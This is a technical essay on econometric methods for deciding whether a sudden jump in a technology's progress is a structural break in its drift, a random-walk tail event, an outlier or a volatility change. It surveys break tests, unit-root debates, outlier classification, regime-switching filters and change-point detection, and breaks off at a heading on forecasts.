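The standard sup-F test doesn't check for breaks in the latest 15% of the record, the part that matters most to a forecaster. The Chow test can check for a break there if its date is specified in advance, but with only a few gains after that date, the test is reliable only if the shocks are normally distributed. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews 2002) introduced a test that doesn't require normal shocks and works with as few as one observation after the possible break.

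For yearly gains, the analyst adds up the deviations of the last m gains from the estimated drift, squares the sum and divides by m. The analyst then repeats the calculation for every run of m consecutive years in the earlier record to see how large the result usually is. The p-value is the share of earlier runs with a result at least as large as the latest one. The critical value therefore comes from the technology's own earlier record and reflects any heavy tail that has already appeared in it.

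Short records limit how much this test can show. In the running example, no earlier gain is nearly as far from the drift as the gain in year 21, so the calculated p-value is zero. But if nothing changed and the shocks are independent, each of the 21 years is equally likely to have the most extreme gain, so the chance that it falls in the last year is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The result would be the same for a gain of 0.80 or 8.0. The forecast calculation gave a much smaller probability, 0.05%, because it assumed that the shocks were normally distributed.

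The test also can't distinguish a drift break from a volatility break or a tail event, because larger shocks alone tend to trigger it, as van Norden notes. Volatility in the Canadian productivity data fell after 1987, so van Norden scaled up the later fluctuations to match the earlier ones before testing. In simulations based on those data, the test had an even chance of detecting a doubling of trend growth (from 1.4% to 2.8% a year) after about six quarters. If growth rose by only half, detection took about five years.

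Results near the end of a record can also be short-lived. When van Norden repeated the test on the productivity figures as Statistics Canada published them each quarter from 1990 to 2009, most signs of a break appeared during recessions and disappeared as new data arrived. Some disappeared because the agency revised old figures. A break in early 1999 looked convincing until a revision in May 2002 removed all evidence of it.

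### When the test finds no break

A test may find no break in a short series because it has too little data. Three years after the drift doubles, the Chow test with a fixed date misses the change 46% of the time. If the drift is constant, the test correctly finds no break 95% of the time. Finding no break is therefore only about twice as likely under a constant drift as under a doubled one, which makes it weak evidence of stability. With only one year of data after the possible change, that result is almost equally likely in both cases.

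In an extreme case from Hansen's 1992 article, growth in US output in one year seemed to carry over into the next much more strongly between 1930 and 1947 than in the rest of the 1889 to 1987 data, yet a stability test found no significant change. Hansen then simulated data in which both the carry-over and the volatility shifted as the estimates suggested. The test detected the shift in carry-over only 11% of the time, no more often than it gave false alarms in stable data, because the changes in volatility hid the shift. The original result therefore couldn't show whether the carry-over had changed.

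Economists were similarly slow to detect a change in US productivity growth. By the early 2000s, most believed that trend growth had risen around 1995. But according to van Norden's review, Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen wrote that in ordinary tests as late as 1998, the business cycle accounted for the faster growth and there was no real evidence of a new trend. In 2004, some economists still disputed that the trend had changed.

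A confidence interval for the change in drift is more informative than the result of a significance test. Suppose the three gains after the jump year average 0.30, so the estimated change from the old drift of 0.20 is 0.10. With a volatility of 0.15, the t-statistic is only 1.1, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.09 to 0.29. The data are compatible with no change, and also with a new drift of 0.49, more than twice the old one.

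## Why random walks and breaks are mistaken for each other

How to test for a drift break depends on how long shocks last. If shocks are permanent, the analyst should compare yearly gains, but if they fade, a test on the levels is far more sensitive. However, a break can mislead the tests that distinguish permanent shocks from fading ones. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, call this a circular testing problem. It has led economists to make two opposite mistakes.

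### A break mistaken for a random walk

The usual test for a random walk asks whether the next gain depends on the current level:

gain(t) = a + bt + ρ × y(t−1) + shock(t)

In a random walk, ρ is zero, which economists call a unit root. If the data vary around a fixed line, ρ is negative, because an unusually high level tends to be followed by a small gain. It is −1 if a deviation from the line disappears within a year, and −0.15 if 85% of it remains, as with the solar installation costs that Baumgärtner and Farmer studied. The test rejects the random walk only if the estimate of ρ is clearly below zero.

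In 1982 the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied this test to 14 annual US series, some a century long. They could not reject a random walk for any series except the unemployment rate. Byrne and Perman (2006) write in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* that many researchers concluded that permanent shocks were widespread in economic data.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a single break could produce the same result. Suppose a series scatters around a fixed line for 20 years, then shifts up by 0.60 and scatters around the higher line for another 20. A straight line through all 40 years fits neither half. Apart from the scatter, the series lies above it for about 7 years, below it for 13, above it for 13 and below it for 7. These long runs look like the effects of shocks that never fade, although every shock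 except the shift disappeared within a year. Perron also proved that the standard test fails even in arbitrarily long records.

Perron therefore added a break to the model. For the Nelson and Plosser data, the break was a sudden change of level at the crash of 1929, and the test then rejected a random walk for 11 of the 14 series, all except consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money. For quarterly US output after the Second World War, Perron used a change of slope at the oil shock of 1973 and again rejected a random walk.

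These verdicts assume, as Perron stated, that the 1929 crash and the later slowdown came from outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. If the crash was instead a tail event of that process, giving it a separate term in the model removes the strongest evidence that shocks last. The test can't settle which it was, because the analyst has to decide that before running it.

### The dispute over Perron's dates

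Perron took the dates from economic history and used critical values that treat them as fixed in advance. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected in 1992 that people single out 1929 and 1973 because of what the data did in those years. They repeated the test at every possible date and kept the result least favourable to a random walk. A search like this needs a stricter threshold, as with the sup-F test. According to Stock (1994), in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, the t-statistic for ρ in one version of the test must fall below −4.13 instead of −3.12 at the 10% level.

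Zivot and Andrews simulated thresholds for each series and rejected a random walk only for real output, nominal output and industrial production. Thresholds from theory that assumes a long record would have given six rejections instead of three. In 1997 Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell searched for two breaks and rejected a random walk for five series. The table below gives Byrne and Perman's count of the results, with the unemployment rate left out of the last three rows.

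| Test | Breaks allowed | Random walk kept | Random walk rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser | none | 13 | 1 |
| Perron | one, at a date from history | 3 | 10 |
| Zivot and Andrews | one, at a date found by searching | 10 | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell | two, at dates found by searching | 8 | 5 |

The objection to Perron's dates is sound, but the search method is also flawed. It tests a random walk without a break against a trend with a break, and leaves out a random walk whose drift changes. The test can reject the random walk for such a series, and the analyst will then wrongly report a trend with noise.

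Failing to reject a random walk is also weak evidence for one. Stock calculates that with 100 observations, and 90% of each gap from trend remaining after one period, the standard test detects the return to trend only 19% of the time. Most technology records cover only about 25 years. By the same approximation, the test reaches a 19% detection rate at that length only if gaps close much faster, with 60% remaining after a year. The choice between a random walk and a return to trend still matters, because the two models can describe the same series very differently. In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, Rudebusch (1992) found this for many of the Nelson and Plosser series.

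Kejriwal and Lopez tried to avoid both flaws with data on output per person in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2006. They first looked for breaks with tests that work under either noise model, then tested for a random walk while allowing the same breaks under both hypotheses. Thirteen countries had clear changes of slope, many of them around the world wars. The United States and Denmark had only changes of level, Australia and Canada had no breaks, and the results for France and Switzerland were ambiguous. They could not reject a random walk in any country, even at the 10% level. An earlier study that searched for two breaks had rejected it in 12 of 16 countries.

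So a series can be a random walk and also have breaks in its drift. These tests have low power, so the result is not conclusive, but it fits a model in which ordinary shocks are permanent and the drift occasionally changes.

Allowing more breaks will not settle whether a jump is a random-walk tail event or a structural break. A random walk is the limiting case of a trend that breaks every year, as Kejriwal and Lopez point out, so with enough breaks the two models become the same. Kejriwal and Lopez allowed at most two breaks in 137 years.

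### A random walk mistaken for a break

The opposite mistake, seeing breaks in a random walk, comes from fitting straight lines to its levels. Suppose a technology follows a random walk with constant drift for 30 years. Its distance from the drift line in any year is the sum of all the shocks up to then. The distances in years 20 and 21 share 20 shocks and differ by one, so their correlation is 0.98. Even the distances in years 10 and 20 have a correlation of 0.71. As a result, the series stays on one side of a fitted line for years at a time.

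A line with a kink can follow one of these arcs. If 30 points scatter independently around a straight line, adding a kink at the midpoint reduces the expected sum of squared deviations by about 4%. For a random walk, the reduction is about 37%. The ordinary t-statistic assumes that deviations are independent, so it counts a single arc as many separate pieces of evidence. At the 5% level, it falsely indicates a change of slope in about 60% of 30-year random walks. These figures are for a kink fixed at the midpoint in advance.

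A longer record makes the problem worse, because the typical t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years. In *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, Phillips and Durlauf (1988) developed the theory of what happens when a straight trend is wrongly fitted to a random walk. Earlier researchers had studied this mistake mostly by simulation.

False breaks also tend to appear near the middle of the record. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold found in *Spurious Break* (1995) that least squares can place a break there even when a random walk has none, and Bai proved this tendency mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break* (1998). A simple calculation suggests why. The expected sum of squared deviations of a random walk around its best-fitting line is roughly proportional to the square of its length, so 30 years give 900 units. Fitting separate lines to two 15-year halves reduces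 this to 225 + 225 = 450, while splitting the record after five years reduces it only to 25 + 625 = 650. If the scatter were independent from year to year, the expected sum would be the same wherever the split fell. A break near the middle of a short record therefore deserves extra suspicion if the analyst found it in the levels.

Using an information criterion to choose the number of breaks doesn't prevent the mistake. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) showed in *Spurious number of breaks* that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) finds breaks in a random walk that has none. They suggest that BIC approximates what a person would infer from a graph, so looking at the chart doesn't prevent the mistake either.

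A tail event makes a random walk look even more like a structural break. In the running example, suppose every gain from year 1 to year 25 is 0.20 except for a gain of 0.80 in year 21. A line fitted to the levels with a kink at year 20 has a slope of 0.21 before the kink and 0.34 after it, and the change in slope has a t-statistic of about 6. The drift never changed, but the fitted line steepens because the jump raised every level from year 21 on.

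### Three ways to avoid a false break

The simplest remedy is to test the yearly gains. Taking differences removes the accumulated past shocks and leaves one new shock in each gain, so tests for a change in the average gain apply again, with a dummy variable for the jump year.

Testing gains instead of levels reduces power if the series is really a trend with noise. Each gain then contains the new shock minus the previous year's, so a volatility of 0.15 around the trend becomes 0.21 in the gains. Suppose the drift doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 after 20 years. Three years later, the expected t-statistic is about 3.9 in the levels but only 1.5 in the gains. An analyst who routinely tests gains will seldom report a false break but may miss a real one that a test on levels would detect.

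Another approach is to keep the levels and set the threshold with a bootstrap that simulates random walks of the same length, using the drift and volatility estimated from the gains. For a kink fixed at the midpoint of a 30-year record, this raises the 5% threshold for t from about 2 to about 9. With a threshold that high, the test would miss many real changes in a series whose shocks fade.

Econometricians have also designed trend-break tests that work under both noise models. In *Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor calculate one t-statistic from the levels and another from the gains, then take a weighted average of the two. The weights depend on the data, and in a long record the statistic suited to the actual noise gets most of the weight. If the break date is unknown, the test uses the largest value of each statistic across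 all the dates searched.

*Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*, by Perron and Yabu, uses a different method. As Casini and Perron describe it, the method first estimates what share of each deviation from trend carries over to the next period. If the estimate is within about 1/√T of 1, where T is the number of observations, the method sets it to 1 and treats the series as a random walk. It then subtracts that share of the previous value from each observation and tests what remains for a shift in trend. With 25 observations, any estimate above 0.8 counts as a random walk, so the solar installation costs, with a carry-over of 0.85, would probably be treated as one.

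When the date is known, the weighted test loses no power in very long records, whichever noise model is true. Casini and Perron report that the Perron–Yabu test is generally more powerful than the weighted test. But if shocks are permanent, a robust test needs at least as much data as the best test on gains, so the delay is still about three years with a date fixed in advance and about seven with a search. In a short record, a robust test may also misidentify the kind of noise.

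A large jump can cause false alarms even in tests built for either kind of noise. Kejriwal and Lopez simulated random walks of 150 and 200 observations with a constant drift and a single jump. When the jump was 4 standard deviations, as in the running example, a joint test for a change in level or slope rejected stability in a substantial fraction of the samples, and the fraction was no lower for the longer records. Tests for a change in slope alone, which allow the level to shift, were more accurate, although the Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor test in particular still gave too many false alarms. A slope test that allows level shifts is therefore the better choice for checking whether the drift has changed.

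### Why a frontier series looks like a random walk

A frontier series can never fall, so even a lucky result with no lasting effect on the technology looks like a permanent shock. A test may then favour permanent shocks because of how the data were compiled. Several measures of AI capability share this weakness.

The frontier can also bend when the technology isn't changing. If there is one test a year for 30 years, and every result is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance of a new record is 1 in 2 in the second year, 1 in 10 in the tenth and 1 in 30 in the last. The expected number of records, counting the first result, is four, and about half of them come in the first four years. A kinked line fitted to these records would show a slowdown, although neither the technology nor the testing changed.

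More testing has the opposite effect. Suppose the results are normally distributed and the number of tests rises from one a year to ten after year 15. Over the next 15 years, the expected frontier rises by about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 if testing had stayed at one a year. The extra tests alone cause this steeper rise, which looks like faster progress on a chart.

Taking yearly gains doesn't fully solve these problems, because the gains of a frontier series are never negative and include many zeros. A record that stands for five years contributes four zeros in a row, which shouldn't be treated as four independent measurements of a lower drift. A better approach is to analyse all the results, including those that set no record, and account for the number of results each year. If only the records are available, the analyst can simulate underlying results at a constant rate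 of progress, keep the best so far in each simulation, and see how often the test finds a break.

### Resampling correlated points

Analysts often measure confidence in a break by resampling. They draw points at random from the record, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the original size. They fit a kinked line to it, repeat both steps thousands of times, and report how often the slope is steeper after the kink.

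This procedure assumes that the points are independent. If the series is a random walk, every resampled dataset still traces the same arc, with some points missing and others repeated, so the fitted line bends the same way nearly every time. A 30-year random walk with constant drift has about an even chance of producing a t-statistic above 2.8 in absolute value for a kink at its midpoint. When that happens, roughly 99% of the resampled datasets will bend in the same direction. The 99% measures how well the arc survives the loss of a few points, not how often steady progress produces such an arc.

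The bootstrap has to reproduce how shocks accumulate in a random walk. It does this if it draws from the yearly gains' deviations from a single drift and adds them up into new levels. If the deviations are correlated from year to year, the analyst can draw short runs of consecutive deviations instead of single ones. A record of 20 or 30 years contains few separate runs, so the p-value will be rough.

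## Separating one-off jumps, volatility changes and switches of regime

A test for a drift break usually excludes the jump year with a dummy variable. Methods for classifying outliers use both that year and the gains that follow it, because different kinds of event affect later data differently.

### The trace of each kind of outlier

*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) extended the outlier methods that Tsay and others published in the 1980s. Those methods worked well for large, isolated outliers, but several outliers in one series could hide one another or make ordinary observations look like outliers.

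Chen and Liu distinguish four types of outlier. An additive outlier changes a single observation, as a measurement error does. A level shift permanently changes the level of the series. A temporary change fades at a steady rate, and they recommend assuming that 70% of it survives each period. An innovational outlier is an unusually large shock that affects later values as ordinary shocks do. Shocks to a random walk are permanent, so an innovational outlier in a random walk is the same as a level shift, and both correspond to a tail event.

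The four types do not include a change of slope in the levels. An analyst can look for one by adding a fifth pattern, a lasting rise in the yearly gains. The table shows how far each gain would be from the old drift of 0.20 if there were no other shocks.

| Event in year 21 | Year 21 | Year 22 | Year 23 | Year 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier (measurement error) | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
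| Temporary change | +0.60 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Level shift (tail event) | +0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift break to 0.50, plus a shock of 0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

The procedure fits each pattern to the deviations by least squares and divides each estimated size by its standard error. It then labels the outlier with the pattern that has the largest ratio.

At the end of year 21, the statistic is 4.0 for every pattern, so the jump can't be classified yet. IMSL's *ts_outlier_identification* routine treats such a jump as an innovational outlier, which for a random walk amounts to assuming a tail event.

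The gain in year 22 helps separate the types, but not reliably. If the drift and volatility are known, a gain above about 0.11 makes the level shift the best fit of Chen and Liu's types. A gain between −0.16 and 0.11 favours a temporary change, and a lower one favours a measurement error. Even after a permanent jump, ordinary noise pushes the next gain below 0.11 about 28% of the time.

In year 22, a lasting rise in drift that starts in year 21 fits better than a level shift only if that year's gain exceeds about 0.45. If the gains settle at 0.40, twice the old drift, the lasting rise doesn't fit better until year 25. In the first few years after the jump, the label "level shift" therefore doesn't rule out a drift break. SAS's *Detecting Outliers*, another software manual, notes that level shifts sometimes accompany a change in the mechanism behind a series.

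The procedure can mislabel jumps in frontier series. In the running example, three zero gains follow a false record, each 0.20 below the drift, and the best-fitting label is a temporary change. An analyst might then look for a real advance that wore off.

Chen and Liu tested the method on simulated series of 100 observations with normal noise. In a model close to a random walk, they placed a level shift of 4 standard deviations at observation 40. With their recommended thresholds, the procedure correctly identified the shift's type and position in more than 90% of the series. For a shift of 3 standard deviations, it did so in 66% to 75%. A technology with 25 yearly gains provides far fewer observations for estimating the ordinary noise and determining what follows the jump.

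They also tried noise from an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. The procedure still picked out the extreme values but couldn't distinguish outliers from regular draws in the tail. Classification can show that the jump in year 21 was permanent, but not whether it came from the same noise distribution as the changes in earlier years.

### Testing for a volatility break

The best-known test for a volatility break comes from Inclán and Tiao (1994), in *Use of Cumulative Sums of Squares for Retrospective Detection of Changes*. The analyst squares each gain's deviation from the drift and adds up the squares. With C(k) for the sum over the first k years and T for the length of the record,

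D(k) = C(k)/C(T) − k/T

If volatility is constant, about half of the total should accumulate in half of the time, and D(k) stays near zero. The test statistic is √(T/2) times the largest absolute value of D(k). In a long record with constant volatility, it exceeds 1.36 5% of the time. To find several breaks, the analyst splits the record at each break and repeats the test on the pieces.

Squaring gives a jump a lot of weight. The shock of 0.60 in year 21 adds 0.36 to the sum of squares, as much as 16 typical years. If the first 20 years were typical, they make up 95% of the record but only 56% of the sum, which gives a statistic of 1.29, just below the threshold. A shock of 0.63 would have pushed the statistic over the threshold, and the test would have indicated a change in volatility because of one year.

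A test with a fixed date has the same weakness. Suppose the analyst compares the average squared deviation from year 21 onwards with the average before it, and every gain after the jump is typical. In year 24 the later average is 4.8 times the earlier one, while the 5% threshold for normal shocks is 2.9. The difference remains significant until year 31, whereas the false signal of a higher drift disappears by year 23.

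The remedy is again to leave out the jump year. If volatility has risen from 0.15 to 0.40, the fixed-date test detects the rise about 73% of the time after three further gains. Smaller increases take longer to detect.

Leaving out one year doesn't help if the noise is heavy-tailed throughout. Rodrigues and Rubia (2006), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Variance with Additive Outliers and Measurement Errors*, showed that in long records with independent shocks, the typical size of the Inclán–Tiao statistic is multiplied by √((κ − 1)/2), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Normal shocks have a kurtosis of 3, so the factor is 1. Student t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom have a kurtosis of 9, which doubles the statistic's typical size. A test meant to give 5% false alarms then gives about 75%, and a longer record doesn't fix this.

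In a version of the model with normal noise and fixed-size outliers, Rodrigues and Rubia find that tests for volatility breaks produce too many false breaks when outliers affect fewer than a third of the observations, and too few when they affect more. Jumps in technology data are rare, so false volatility breaks are the more likely problem.

A later test by Piotr Kokoszka and Remigijus Leipus replaces the assumed kurtosis with an estimate from the data. In Rodrigues and Rubia's simulations with 1,000 independent observations, outliers didn't raise the test's false-alarm rate. But in a short record, large outliers can still hide a real break or pull its estimated date towards the middle of the record.

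This correction also requires finite kurtosis, which Student t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom don't have. *Generalized Extreme Value Approximation to the CUMSUMQ Test for Constant Unconditional Variance* (Carrion-i-Silvestre and Sansó, 2023) offers a version whose critical values depend on how heavy the tail is. The analyst then has to know or estimate the tail's heaviness, and 25 yearly gains give little information about it.

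Short records are a more basic obstacle. In *ICSS*, a software package for the Inclán–Tiao procedure, Köstlmeier (2021) describes the procedure's results as comparable to those of more laborious methods for series of at least 200 observations, but few technologies have 200 years of yearly measurements.

### A model with hidden states

A regime-switching model assigns a probability to each interpretation of a jump and updates it every year, whereas outlier labels and break tests give a single classification. The economist James Hamilton introduced the standard version of the model in 1989 to describe recessions.

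*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) describes two views of a recession. One is that a recession is just a run of unusually bad shocks, and the division into booms and recessions is an arbitrary summary. The other is that different forces drive the economy for a time. The same disagreement arises over a year of exceptional technological progress.

In the model, the economy is always in one of two unobserved states, expansion or recession, each with its own average growth rate. Transition probabilities give the chance that the economy stays in its current state or switches to the other. Hamilton estimated the growth rates and transition probabilities from US output data alone, and they nearly matched those calculated using the official recession dates. In quarters officially classed as expansions, output grew at an annual rate of 4.5% on average, and the expansion continued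 into the next quarter 95% of the time.

Suppose a technology switches between a slow state with a drift of 0.20 and a fast state with a drift of 0.40, and its volatility is 0.15 in both. Each year, it has a 3% chance of switching if it is in the slow state and a 10% chance if it is in the fast state. Slow periods therefore last 33 years on average, and fast periods last 10.

The calculation, called the Hamilton filter, repeats three steps for each year of data. Let p be the probability that the technology was in the fast state the previous year.

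1. Predict the state before seeing the new gain. The probability of the fast state is q = 0.90p + 0.03(1 − p).
2. Weigh the new gain by calculating its likelihood in each state, L(fast) and L(slow).
3. Update the probability to q × L(fast) / [q × L(fast) + (1 − q) × L(slow)].

The result becomes p for the following year.

### One jump under two noise models

If the technology was certainly in the slow state in year 20, the predicted probability of the fast state in year 21 is 3%. The gain of 0.80 in year 21 is 4 standard deviations above the slow drift and 2.7 above the fast one. With normal noise, this gain is 85 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow state, so observing it raises the probability of the fast state from 3% to 72%.

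If the noise instead follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility, a gain of 0.80 is still more likely in the fast state, but only by a factor of 4.4. The probability of the fast state then rises to just 12%. Both calculations use the same data, drifts, volatility and prior, so the assumed tail alone determines whether the fast state is probable or improbable after one jump.

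The two noise models even disagree about which gains are the best evidence of a faster drift.

| Gain | How many times as likely in the fast state: normal noise | Student t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.48 | 5.0 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 85 | 4.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.7 million | 1.6 |

With normal noise, the evidence for the fast state grows without limit as the gain gets larger. With the heavier tail, the evidence peaks at a gain of about 0.48 and then declines, so a moderately large gain can be stronger evidence for the fast state than a very large one. A gain of 2.00 is so far from both drifts that it would take a huge shock to produce it in either state, so it provides almost no evidence about which state the technology is in.

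Data from later years bring the two probabilities closer together. The predicted probability of the fast state in year 22 is 66% with normal noise, because the fast state may have ended, and 13% with Student t noise. A gain of 0.40 in year 22 raises the probabilities to 83% and 54%, and a second gain of 0.40 brings both close to 90%. If the gains return to 0.20 instead, both probabilities fall, but the initial result under normal noise takes several years to reverse.

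| After year | Gains of 0.40 after the jump: normal noise | Student t noise | Gains of 0.20 after the jump: normal noise | Student t noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 72% | 12% | 72% | 12% |
| 22 | 83% | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| 23 | 88% | 89% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 24 | | | 11% | 0.5% |

Later gains also improve the estimate for year 21 itself. Hamilton calls this a smoothed inference. After a gain of 0.40 in year 22, the probability that the technology was already in the fast state in year 21 is 85% with normal noise and 44% with Student t noise. Waiting for one more observation works well for recessions, where economists have the advantage of many past examples to learn from. Since 2005 Hamilton has published a recession probability for each quarter one quarter late, without later revision, and these probabilities have closely tracked the official dates.

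### Adding a volatile state

So far the model has no state for a volatility break. Suppose the technology can also enter a volatile state, with the old drift of 0.20 but a volatility of 0.40, and the same 3% prior as the fast state. With normal noise, the gain of 0.80 now gives the volatile state a probability of 76%, the fast state 18% and the slow state 7%. The fast state's probability falls from 72% to 18% only because the model now includes another explanation for a large gain.

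After a gain of 0.40 in year 22, the volatile state has a probability of 50% and the fast state 36%, if the two are equally persistent. Only a longer run of gains can distinguish them, since gains should cluster around 0.40 in the fast state and scatter widely around 0.20 in the volatile one.

Heavy-tailed noise and volatility breaks are closely related. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) shows that Student t noise is equivalent to normal noise whose variance is drawn afresh for each observation. A year with a large variance produces a tail event, and the next year's variance is independent of it. If large variances instead persist from year to year, the series has a volatility break. The jump itself is about equally probable under both explanations, but more extreme years are likely to follow if it came from a volatility break.

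A regime-switching model can also have heavy-tailed shocks. Hamilton cites Michael Dueker's model of stock returns, in which the heaviness of the tails changes with the regime. A technology record of 20 or 30 years is too short to estimate so many parameters reliably.

### Change-point methods that withstand outliers

Regime-switching models require the analyst to specify the number of states. Change-point methods, such as Bai and Perron's, let each segment of the record have any average. A common version minimises the total squared deviation from the segment averages plus a penalty for each segment.

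A method that fits segments using squared deviations can mistake a single jump for two breaks. Suppose the record has 25 gains, all close to 0.20 except the one in year 21, and the penalty is the usual BIC value of 2 ln(25) = 6.4 variances per change. Giving year 21 its own segment requires two changes, which adds 12.9 variances in penalties but reduces the squared deviations by about 15. The method therefore reports one break before the jump and another after it.

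*Bayesian Model for Multiple Change-points Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2014) reports that two standard methods that assume normal noise detected several false changes in simulated data with one real change and Student t noise with 3 degrees of freedom.

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, proposed using the biweight loss, which caps each gain's squared deviation at K². They proved that if the loss has no upper limit, a sufficiently extreme outlier will always get its own segment. This applies even to the absolute deviation, which many statisticians regard as robust.

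If the cap K is 2 standard deviations (0.30 in the running example), the jump adds at most 4 variances to the total. This is less than the penalty for even one change, so the method treats year 21 as an outlier and keeps a single drift. With a cap of 3 standard deviations, the value in Fearnhead and Rigaill's simulations, the jump can add up to 9 variances, so the method would still report a break at the end of year 21, when a new segment needs only one change.

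The cap that provides this protection also makes real changes in drift harder to detect. Every segment must be longer than the penalty divided by the cap, here 6.4/4 = 1.6, so the shortest possible segment is two years. A faster period that lasts only one year is treated as an outlier. Even without the cap, a drift that doubles to 0.40 must typically last about five years before the improvement in fit exceeds the penalty for adding a break. The cap increases that time because it discards some of the evidence from the years with the largest gains.

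Fearnhead and Rigaill illustrate both effects with measurements from a probe in a borehole. The readings change abruptly when the probe enters a new layer of rock, but the probe also sometimes malfunctions and records very low values. With squared deviations, the method mistook malfunctions for new layers. With the capped loss, it found all the obvious layers and ignored the malfunctions, but it detected most changes only after 21 to 27 observations, and one fainter change after 40. They had chosen a large penalty because neighbouring readings were correlated, and this penalty imposed a minimum segment length of 18 observations. A delay that long would make detection useless for a technology with one observation a year.

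In simulations with Student t noise, the capped loss usually gave the most accurate averages when the tails were heavy, and it lost little accuracy when the noise was nearly normal. The exception was a series that kept switching between short segments and returning to the same average, where the method could treat all the observations in alternate segments as outliers. A technology that progresses in short bursts would cause the same problem.

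Some robust tests handle a cluster of large gains less well than the capped loss does. They shrink each extreme value to a fixed distance from the overall average before calculating a CUSUM, so they treat three gains of 0.80 the same as gains of 0.70, 1.20 and 2.00. Under the capped loss, three similar gains can form a segment with a new average, while three scattered ones fit no single average well and count as outliers.

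The cap also works for monitoring. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) applies it to a method that processes each observation as it arrives. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) derives lower bounds on the detection delay when the data contain outliers or heavy tails, so better algorithms can remove only part of the delay.

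### Bayesian online detection

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a way to revise the probability of a recent break after every observation. The method tracks the run length, the time since the last change. Each year the run either grows by one year or ends. The chance that it ends is the hazard, which the analyst chooses in advance.

For every possible run length, the method predicts the next gain using only the data from that run. If the prediction is good, that run length becomes more probable. It resembles the Hamilton filter, except that each new run's drift is drawn from a prior distribution instead of being one of two fixed values.

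Suppose the hazard is 3%, the noise is normal with a volatility of 0.15, and the drift of a new run is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.20. If the only possibilities are that the old run continued or that a new one began in year 21, the gain of 0.80 implies a probability of about 69% that a new one began. This is close to the Hamilton filter's 72% and depends just as much on the assumption of normality.

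Adams and MacKay also tested their method on the borehole data, and the changes it detected matched the visible ones. But according to Fearnhead and Rigaill, they used a cleaned version of the data with the malfunctions removed. The test therefore didn't show whether the method can separate outliers from changes. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) calls the method's lack of robustness to outliers a significant flaw, and gives unusual observations less weight in the updates so that a single one can't force a new run.

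Adams and MacKay's method can also detect changes in volatility. They applied it to daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975, holding the mean at zero and allowing the variance to change. For yearly technology data, an analyst would have to let both the drift and the volatility change, and a new run would start with almost no information about either.

### When there are few past switches

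All these probabilities depend on how often states change. If we could observe the states, we could estimate the yearly chance of leaving the slow state by dividing the number of past exits by the number of years spent in that state. For a technology that has left it once in 20 years, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

That range is too wide for the filter's result to be reliable. Replacing the 3% prior for year 21 with the lower or upper end of the interval changes the probability of the fast state to 10% or 97% with normal noise, and to 0.6% or 59% with Student t noise. The real uncertainty is even larger, because the states are hidden and even the single past switch may have been a shock misread as a switch.

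If a record contains no switch from the slow state to the fast one, the simple estimate of the switching probability is zero. A filter using that estimate would never leave the slow state, however large the gains became. Yet a technology with a 14% chance of switching each year would still go 20 years without a switch about 5% of the time. A record without a switch also contains no information about how long a fast state lasts or how fast progress is during it.

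Comparing the fit of a one-state and a two-state model doesn't solve this problem. If there is only one state, the second state's parameters have no true values for the estimates to approach, so the usual likelihood tests and justification for BIC fail. *Identification-robust moment-based tests for Markov-switching in autoregressive models* (2017) warns that conventional methods can be very misleading here. The better tests, including one by Marine Carrasco, Liang Hu and Werner Ploberger that Hamilton recommends, fit only the one-state model and use simulation to judge the result.

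Bayesian estimation always gives an answer, but the answer may come mostly from the prior, which works like a set of imaginary past observations. If an analyst starts with a prior equivalent to one switch in 33 years and then observes 20 years without a switch, the estimate becomes one in 53, or 1.9% a year. Those 20 years include no time in the fast state, so the estimate of its persistence is the same as the prior.

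The two-state model also assumes that the technology will return to its old drift and that every fast period has the same drift. Siddhartha Chib's model suits a lasting structural break better, because the series moves from one state to the next and never goes back. Forecasters cannot estimate a new state's parameters from earlier data. Hamilton points out that this makes forecasting difficult, and cites Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann, who predict future breaks from the size and duration of past ones.

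Data from other technologies can supply the missing counts. If 50 technologies with 20 years of data each had 30 switches in total, the estimated rate would be 3% a year, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. That narrow interval assumes that the technologies switch independently and at the same rate. Their drifts and volatilities differ widely, so we would need separate evidence that they share a switching rate.

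## What each reading predicts for later years

In year 21 of the running example, log performance rose by 0.80, compared with a previous drift of 0.20 and volatility of 0.15. The recorded level that year is the same under all four readings, but their central forecasts for year 26 range from about 3 to about 16 times the level of year 20.

### Four forecasts for year 26

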